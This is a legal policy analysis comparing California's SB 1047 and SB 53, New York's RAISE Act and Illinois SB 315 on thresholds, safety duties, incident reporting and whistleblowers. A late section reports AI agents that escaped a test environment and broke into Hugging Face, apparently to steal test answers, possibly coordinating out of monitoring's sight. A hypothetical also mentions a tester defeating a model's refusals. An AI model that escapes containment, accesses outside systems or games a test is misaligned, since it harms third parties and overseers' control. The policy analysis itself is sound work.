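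From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset SB 1047's computation thresholds every year. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation while computing got cheaper, or added a test of what models can do. Once the cost threshold determined which models were covered, lowering the computation threshold would have had little effect. Critics were therefore only partly right that the bill could not keep up because nobody could update its threshold to take in other measures, a complaint the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in a July review of the state bills.

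SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act set their financial threshold by a company's yearly revenue instead of the cost of training its model. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts and does not depend on the price of chips, but this test can miss a company that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue. A start-up that had raised $5 billion, spent $300 million of it on training a frontier model and sold nothing would have been a "large developer" under the RAISE Act as passed. Under the amended act and SB 53, it is an ordinary frontier developer with light duties.

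The amendments also extended the law to some companies it had not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments borrow California's two classes of developer. New York's original text had only one class, so a company that had trained a single frontier model but spent less than $100 million had no duties under it.

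A June paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed going further by regulating large AI businesses themselves, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers. It argued that any list of model characteristics may soon go out of date. SB 53 goes only part of the way, because a company still has to train a model above 10^26 operations before its revenue matters.

### Dangerous models below the line, harmless ones above it

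Better training methods can make a model dangerous even when it is trained with less computation than the threshold. So can knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs and gains much of its ability at a fraction of the cost.

An early version of SB 1047 tried to catch such models by capability, covering a model below the computation line if it had "similar general capability". ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), a critique from a Washington technology think tank, called this condition largely unintelligible because the bill did not define "similar", the benchmark or the threshold. The objection was reasonable, since a company with 20,000 chips could not have known before training whether the law applied to it, and might have disputed the answer afterwards. The clause was gone by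 the summer of 2024, which *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* attributes to political pressure.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed, took a narrower approach, expressly covering distilled models if they learned from a frontier model and their own computation cost over $5 million. Developers know whether they have used distillation, so this was easier to apply than a general comparison of abilities, although the definition still required "similar or equivalent capabilities". The amendments deleted this provision. Under the current texts, the computation used to train the larger model probably does not count towards the smaller one, since the developer is training a new model rather than modifying the old one.

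Fine-tuning by outsiders raises a related problem because it can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. But read literally, the definition covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, which may have been a mistake. SB 53 excludes most outside fine-tuners. It defines a frontier developer by how much computation "the person has used", so a small firm that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it lightly is probably not covered.

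According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and also lets officials designate models below it case by case because of their capabilities. This power handles unexpectedly capable models better than a fixed threshold does, but it requires an agency with the staff to test models, which neither California nor New York had when it wrote its bills.

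The opposite error is to burden harmless models. A company might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a weather model on satellite data. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have covered that model because they applied to any artificial intelligence model above their thresholds. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude it because they apply only to general-purpose models. They also exclude a large model trained only on genetic sequences, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, excludes specialised models of any size.

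This error will become more common as chips get cheaper and runs of 10^26 operations become routine. The revenue test limits the damage, because a smaller company with a routine model must only file a short report and meet a few other light duties. LawAI, a legal research group, recommended combining tests in this way in its comments to the expert group Newsom convened after the veto. It called computation thresholds an excellent initial filter and suggested pairing them with exemptions, tiers and capability tests.

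Neither state lets an official change the threshold for who is covered. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability test does poorly on both criteria, so the department may well recommend another numerical threshold. New York's new AI office will send the legislature its own suggestions starting in 2028.

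### SB 1047: reasonable care and a bar on release

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a court would look at what the developer knew or should have found out. American judges often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under that formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

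Say a safeguard costs $5 million and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a prudent company buys the safeguard. If the chance is really 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million and skipping the safeguard is defensible. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities for an AI model to within a factor of ten, which is the main difficulty with applying the standard to frontier developers.

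To guide courts, SB 1047 listed four considerations that were relevant but not conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. A company could follow its own protocol exactly and still lose in court if the protocol was poor.

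The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person had done it, and any other grave harm of comparable severity. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

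Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and build the ability to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, publish a redacted copy, and put senior staff in charge of following it. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied, and it had to cover what might happen after people modified the model.

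More duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill barred the release. Within 30 days of a first release, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

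The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy "controlled by a developer", a narrower duty than its critics tended to suggest. A company that had released its weights for download did not have to switch off other people's copies, which would have been impossible. The bill also required the developer to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down resources that customers were using to train or run models.

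Open-weight developers still had reason to worry about the rest of the bill, because the duty of care extended to risks from modified copies they no longer controlled. A cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing the weights. Supporters could answer that a company that cannot recall a model should think harder before releasing it.

None of the later texts requires a shutdown capability, but Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (September 2026) reported that Governor Hochul was considering an emergency "kill switch" requirement for advanced models that go out of control.

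### The RAISE Act before and after its amendments

The RAISE Act as passed still barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...", but it had fewer surrounding requirements. Before deploying, the developer had to adopt and publish a safety protocol, keep records detailed enough to replicate its tests and "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. Deployment, rather than training, triggered these duties, and the text did not mention reasonable care.

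That omission could have mattered in court. Under a pure standard of care, a company that tested diligently and missed a danger has a defence. New York's ban depended on the risk the release created, so a diligent company might still have broken it. It is uncertain how far a judge would have taken this, because "unreasonable" comes from negligence law and involves some of the same balancing.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written between the signing and the amendments, noted that the act did not quantify unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the phrase gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. The attorney general would have chosen which cases to bring, but a court would have decided them, as with most negligence standards. The sounder complaint is that a developer could not have known on the day of release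 whether the risk was unreasonable.

New York defined critical harm more precisely than California had, as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Under this definition, developers were responsible for what other people did with their models only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design or security could have prevented it.

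The amendments repealed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the duty to keep replicable test records, and the state's right to see the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law requires. They also narrowed the definition of "deploy." The original act counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, so the ban covered internal use as well as public release. Under the amended act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party.

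Other changes made the act stricter. The original prohibited false statements only if the developer made them knowingly. The amended act prohibits any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk unless it was reasonable and made in good faith, so a careless statement can now be a violation. Developers must now manage risks that could cause more than 50 casualties, down from 100, though the harm must now come from a single incident. The new AI office can also write rules that require further reporting or publication.

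### SB 53: publish your rules and follow them

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a capability potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the role of risk assessments in decisions to release a model. Another subject is internal use of its models, including the chance that a model gets around the company's oversight.

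The law does not prescribe any threshold or safeguard. A company may choose its own threshold for "potentially catastrophic" as long as it explains how it defines and assesses that threshold. Once the company has a framework, violating it breaks state law, and the company must review it every year.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. They can include all of this in the model card or system card, the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model. Companies may redact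 trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify any redaction as far as they safely can.

A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old rule would have stopped, and explain the change a month later. The ban on misleading statements limits this, since a developer that left the old framework on its website and claimed to be following it would be misstating its compliance. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would prevent the delay in disclosure.

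The amended RAISE Act follows this structure with small differences. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it only to describe how the company "approaches" each one. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts and does not address the model's safety.

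| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety rules | Before training | Before deployment | Published framework for large developers | The same, "in detail" |
| Level of safety the law demands | Reasonable care | Appropriate safeguards | None beyond the company's own rules | None beyond the company's own rules |
| Bar on release | At unreasonable risk | At unreasonable risk | None | Only if the disclosure statement or fee is missing |
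| Internal use | Under the same bar | Under the same bar | Covered by the framework; summaries go to the state | The same |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Test results | Keep replicable records | Keep replicable records | Large developers publish summaries | Large developers publish summaries |

### A standard of conduct or a duty to disclose

The best argument for a standard of conduct is that a disclosure duty sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A company whose framework promises very little can hardly break it, while one that promises a lot takes on more legal exposure, which gives its lawyers a reason to soften the wording. The National Law Review's guide to the amended RAISE Act advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment and to match public commitments with actual practice. That is sound advice, but the easiest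 way for a company to follow it is to commit to less.

A standard of care measures each company against what a prudent competitor would do. It can become stricter as knowledge improves, without a new statute. If most developers adopt a useful safeguard, a company that goes without it starts to look negligent.

Supporters of disclosure answer that nobody yet knows what a prudent AI developer does. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes a historical parallel, but uses it to argue for expert, central regulation. In 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, Congress required inspectors to check that steamboats were safe and carried "suitable" lifeboats, but did not define "safe" or "suitable". Standards varied from place to place. The *Henry Clay* carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it was lost in 1852, and at least 70 people died. Congress then listed the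 permitted boiler materials, specified the number of lifeboats and required a pressure test.

Congress could be that specific because engineers knew how to test a boiler. No comparable test exists for catastrophic risk from AI, as Russell and Amodei both told the Senate in 2023. A legislature that requires "reasonable care" today leaves a judge to decide what that means, possibly years after the release and with hindsight. A duty to publish a framework at least lets a company know whether it has complied.

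Disclosure also turns existing promises into obligations. Before SB 53, the large developers published safety frameworks voluntarily and could drop them without breaking any law aimed at AI. John Bailey of AEI argues that mandatory transparency should come first because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If several companies publish their thresholds, a later legislature can also compare them and use them to write a standard.

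This argument depends on companies assessing themselves competently and reporting honestly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* doubted that they would, citing GPT-4 capabilities that OpenAI's testers had missed before release. The note was criticizing SB 1047, but the criticism applies more strongly to SB 53, which relies on the company's assessment at every stage and gives no official the job of judging whether the framework is any good. New York may do a little better, since The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review companies' frameworks, although the act gives nobody the power to reject one.

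The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act leave other legal duties in place. An injured person may still be able to sue for negligence, and the published framework could help show what the company knew. But such a suit normally has to wait until somebody is hurt. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, an unreasonably risky release would itself have been a violation, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it.

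Legislators have still moved towards disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment's July review found that later state bills put less weight on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, citing laws in California and New York and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. This consensus is easier to reach because companies that already publish their frameworks need to do little more to comply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether they can reuse existing frameworks and documents.

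### One worrying test result under four laws

Suppose the company with 50,000 chips also has $2 billion in yearly revenue. A month before it releases a new model, its testers find that people with no biology training plan the production of a dangerous pathogen far better with the model than with a search engine. The model refuses direct requests, but one tester gets around the refusals in an afternoon. A rival is about to launch a similar product.

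Under SB 1047, the company would have to record the test so that an outsider could repeat it, assess whether the model could materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If someone could still defeat the safeguards in an afternoon, the company would have to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, the company could not release the model, or use it internally except for training, evaluation or complying with the law. A release would look careless if other developers had held back models with similar results, but the company would have a better defence if they had all released theirs.

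The RAISE Act as passed would have much the same result with less procedure. The company would need appropriate safeguards and could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its lawyers might argue that any attack would be the attacker's fault, but the test result weakens that defence because the company can no longer claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. They would have a better chance arguing that an attack was not a "probable" consequence of the release.

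Under SB 53, whether the company can release the model depends on the framework it has already written, because the law itself does not require it to fix the safeguards. If the framework forbids release until outside experts have confirmed that the safeguards hold, releasing the model without that confirmation breaks state law. If the framework requires only that senior managers consider the results, the company can release the model once they have done so. By the time it releases the model, the company must publish a summary of the assessment and its results, with the dangerous details redacted. It may also conclude that the model's help fell short of the "expert-level assistance" in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, in which case the dispute is over whether that conclusion was honest and reasonable.

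The amended RAISE Act produces the same result, with a more detailed framework to check the company against. New York's office would already have the names of the company's owners and contacts. The office could not delay the launch because of the test.

If the same company had revenue of only $200 million, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would still have applied in full, because neither depended on revenue and the company has spent more than $100 million on computation. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it would no longer be a large frontier developer and would not need a framework. It would still be barred from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, but its transparency report could give the release date, the languages and the intended uses without mentioning the test.

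## Drafting the duty to report incidents

Senate witnesses agreed in July 2023 that AI companies should have to report serious problems, but left the details open. Drafters in California, New York and Illinois later had to decide which events a company must report, when the deadline starts to run, which office receives the report and how much of it the public sees. They could copy little from the federal bills of 2024 because those bills relied on voluntary reports.

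SB 53, the RAISE Act as amended and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. They differ mainly in the deadline for reporting and who receives the report. SB 1047 defined a reportable event much more broadly.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An event that raises the risk of critical harm | Four kinds of event, three of which require injury or catastrophic harm | The same | The same |
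| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate rule | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
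| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Public-records requests | No rule for incident reports | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Yearly summary | None | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

### Which events count

The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

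- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

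The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act's definitions, repeats the list, as does the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315.

Loss of control therefore counts only if it injures or kills someone, unless the event also fits another item on the list. The third item would not cover a model that copied itself to outside servers and ran there for a month without harming anybody, but it would if the model had broken someone's wrist. The rule on weights has the same limit. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until it led to an injury. By then the company might be unable to connect the injury to the stolen model.

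The second item depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. On the natural reading, an autonomous cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not qualify. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage under SB 53 or the Illinois law.

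Only the fourth item, on models that deceive their developers, can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it has two conditions. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a company need not report deception it finds in such tests. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

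Under SB 1047, an incident could be reportable even if no one was injured. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the bill, defines a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways: a model acting autonomously in a way no user requested; the theft, misuse or escape of its weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; or unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable critical harm. New York started with a similar rule. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that the bill as passed covered both known critical harms and incidents that demonstrated an increased risk of one.

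The choice between these designs depends on what the reports are for. The Institute for Law & AI argues that mandatory reporting narrows the gap between what companies and governments know about the technology, and that real incidents can help settle disputes about its dangers. An escape that harms nobody reveals as much about a company's controls as one that causes harm, so this argument supports the wider definition. California's legislators gave a similar reason in SB 53's findings, which say that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Their definition, however, mostly covers risks that have already caused harm. Its main advantage is that an injury is easier to recognise than an increase in risk.

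### When the clock starts

New York nearly adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul proposed the same deadline, with reports required only when an incident had definitely taken place. She first treated this as her best offer, but legislative leaders got the deadline cut to 72 hours and added a duty to report when there was reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

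The second change may matter more than the first. Suppose a company has good reason by 5 March 2027 to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms it on 30 March. In New York the report is due on 8 March. In California the company can argue that it discovered the incident only when it was sure, which would give it until 14 April.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred "or" when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. It doesn't say which date governs. The intended date must be the earlier one, since the belief test would otherwise add nothing, but "whichever is earlier" would have removed the doubt. Illinois avoids the problem by using the belief test alone.

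None of these laws starts the reporting period when a careful company would have noticed the incident. The belief test depends on facts the developer has actually learned, so a company that monitors its models closely may have to report sooner than one that barely looks. A drafter could fix this by adding "or should have learned through reasonable monitoring", though that would lead to more argument about what monitoring is reasonable.

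The 24-hour rule was added to SB 53 in July 2025, through amendments described in a California State Assembly committee analysis. It applies once a developer finds that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. But loss of control without deception counts as a critical safety incident only after someone has been injured or killed. If a developer lost control of a model that then threatened a hospital's systems, the rule might not apply until a patient was harmed. The rule can prevent further casualties, but to give warning before anyone is hurt, it should apply to any loss of control that endangers life.

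The 24-hour report goes to the police or another authority suited to the emergency, "as required by law". A company might read that phrase to mean that it must report only when another law already requires it. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the rule with almost no effect, but drafters could remove the phrase. The company must still submit its ordinary report to the state office.

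### Who receives the report

SB 1047 would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who could also have sued companies over their contents. SB 53 sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The office takes confidential filings through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. New York sends reports to a new office, funded by fees on developers, inside the state's financial regulator, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Illinois requires companies to report to both its emergency agency and its Attorney General.

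An emergency agency knows whom to call when people are in danger, but it has little reason to employ AI specialists. A specialist office can compare incidents across companies and spot patterns. A prosecutor can act on a bad report, but that gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it short. This concern remains even if reports first go to another agency, because New York's office must consider passing them to the Attorney General, and California lets its emergency office share them with other state agencies.

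The initial report is brief. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Asking for reasons may discourage reports of borderline events, since a company that is unsure has to argue in writing that the definition applies. States could easily add a box marked "reported as a precaution" for such cases.

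Members of the public can also report incidents, but the offices are required to review only the reports from developers. Large developers must separately send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to the schedule.

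### What the public learns

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Instead, their officials will write yearly reports with "anonymized and aggregated" information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 requires its report to go to the Legislature and the governor. Anonymity will be hard to keep because so few companies train frontier models. If a report said that a model broke into another company's servers in 2026, readers could narrow the developer down to a handful of companies, so officials may write something too vague to be useful.

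SB 1047 exempted safety protocols and audit reports from public-records requests but did not mention incident reports. Their release would have depended on the exemptions in California's general public-records law.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows New York's office to consider reporting or publication requirements beyond those in the statute, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to make a company publish an account of what went wrong and what the company changed. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

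### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, they were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, according to *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026). KQED reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

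Only SB 53 was in force. Illinois's governor had signed SB 315 two weeks earlier, but BillTrack50 gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, the same as that of New York's law. If the intrusion counted as a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, SB 53 required a report by 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI's public announcement came before both dates, but it did not count as filing a report.

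Three of the four items on SB 53's list do not fit the intrusion. It was plainly a loss of control, but the items on loss of control and model weights both require a death or injury, and nobody reported one. The agents also carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but the damage seems to have been far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

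The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because the test was meant to bring out hacking skill inside a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI. An unsupervised attack on a real company is also decent evidence of increased catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques", a term SB 53 does not define. Agents can defeat a control without deceiving anyone, as a burglar does by forcing a lock. But Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had worked together through message boards without human involvement, and the case for deception is stronger if they concealed this from OpenAI's monitoring.

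Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law. LawAI called it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under any of the three state laws. Snow was right about three of the four items. On the fourth, deception, his office may not have had all the facts it needed, because he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its detailed account.

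The New York and Illinois laws use the same words, so they would have raised the same question. Their shorter deadlines would not have produced a report that California's law did not. The belief test might have helped a little, because a company would have had to report once the facts reasonably pointed to deception, even if it was still investigating.

The intrusion would very probably have counted as a reportable incident under SB 1047, because the agents did things nobody had asked for and the controls meant to contain them failed. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the event revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it, but that argument would have been weak because the model had just broken into another company. OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion to the Attorney General by 23 July. The RAISE Act as passed would probably have led to the same result, but New York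 replaced that text in March, before it took effect.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these events triggered California's law. In August OpenAI publicly asked the state to strengthen SB 53. On 4 September the legislators behind the three state laws called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but under older, more general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

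To cover similar cases, a drafter could add a fifth item for incidents in which a frontier model gains unauthorized access to a computer system that belongs to someone other than its developer. That item would have covered July's intrusion without any argument about deception or injury, and it would have excluded failures that stayed inside the company.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a wide definition usually object that it would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Bonta's complaint gives a rough idea of the volume. According to IBTimes UK, it alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents. No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If they are roughly right, and other developers have had similar numbers of incidents,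 a rule covering every loss of control might produce a few hundred reports. A specialist office could read that many, but an emergency agency might struggle to tell the serious ones from the rest.

The same figures weaken the case for relying on companies to volunteer information, since about two-thirds of the alleged incidents had not become public. Sorting reports by severity, as aviation does, would address both concerns. A state could require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and have large developers list the others in the quarterly summaries they already send.

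Short deadlines may also produce mistaken reports, because companies must file before they understand what happened. All three laws let developers correct mistakes by filing an amended report.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to object to reporting, because an initial report need not describe how a model works and the public cannot request it. The risk of a leak is greater when one office passes a report to another. Before sharing a report, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the danger to trade secrets and security, whereas New York's office only "may consider" it.

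Reports that describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed could also help attackers, and a state agency might guard the reports less well than the company does. Leaving technical detail out of the first report and keeping reports confidential both reduce that risk, but confidentiality also keeps the warning from people who could use it to protect themselves.

The law firm MS Law Group compares SB 315's reporting rules to state data-breach laws, which also set a short deadline and specify what a notice must contain. But data-breach laws generally make a company tell the people whose information it lost, and none of the three AI laws makes a developer tell the victim of an incident. This omission made no difference to Hugging Face, which had announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it, but a smaller company might not notice a break-in on its own. A duty to warn affected parties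 in confidence would fill this gap without publishing anything an attacker could use.

Companies can also complain that one incident triggers several deadlines. From January 2027, a developer operating in all three states will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. In Illinois, the report must go to two offices. In an emergency, the developer must also notify the police or a similar authority within 24 hours. Because the states' definitions match, the developer can decide once whether an incident must be reported and send similar reports everywhere within 72 hours. This will be harder if the states interpret "deceptive techniques" differently.

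Under each law, officials can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that declares its intent to follow it satisfies the state rule. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their federal reports when they file them. California would not, so its emergency office might learn of an incident only if federal officials passed it on. Illinois has the strictest condition, since the federal rules must also include independent audits comparable to its own. So far Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for frontier models that a state could designate.

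## Drafting whistleblower protection

A developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the statutory definition, and usually only its own staff can tell a regulator that the judgment was wrong. Few will do so if they might lose their jobs for it.

### The gap in ordinary law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking the law and tells a government agency or a manager. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two limits that matter for AI. The section does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to run safety evaluations and probe models for weaknesses. It also does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, the gap that Toner and Saunders described to the Senate. Before SB 53, an engineer who warned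 the state that her company's model could help someone make a pathogen would probably have had no violation to report.

The problem became public in May 2024, when Vox reported on the OpenAI exit agreements that Saunders later described to the Senate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign one, said the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity clause, and OpenAI told former staff that the company would not enforce it.

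On 4 June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous. The signatories complained of the same gap in the law. They wanted AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If that failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation, while protecting trade secrets where possible.

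The letter was addressed to companies, which could have agreed to all of it and later backed out, whereas a statute is harder to undo. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents SB 53's protections as a response to the concerns of employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### SB 1047 and SB 53, clause by clause

Both California bills protected people who report a danger even if no one has broken a law, but SB 1047 covered far more people.

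| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a lawful danger | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risk | Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Which danger | An unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
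| To whom | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| Anonymous internal channel | Every covered developer, open to contractors' staff on covered models | Large frontier developers, for covered employees |
| Burden of proof | Nothing in the bill; the general Labor Code rule applies to reports of violations | On the employer, once the worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment |
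| Civil penalty for retaliation | The Labor Code's, up to $10,000 | The same |
| Publicity | State may publish a redacted complaint | Reports exempt from public-records requests; yearly summary from 2027 |

#### Who is protected

SB 53 protects "covered employees", but it is unclear who they are. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most people whose work touches AI safety probably qualify. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because the whistleblower chapter counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to loss of property, whereas the definition for company reports requires death or injury. A narrow reading would cover only the staff who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, possibly after an employee has lost her job.

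Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors of large developers as well as employees, according to one California Legislature analysis. The enacted law does not cover contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

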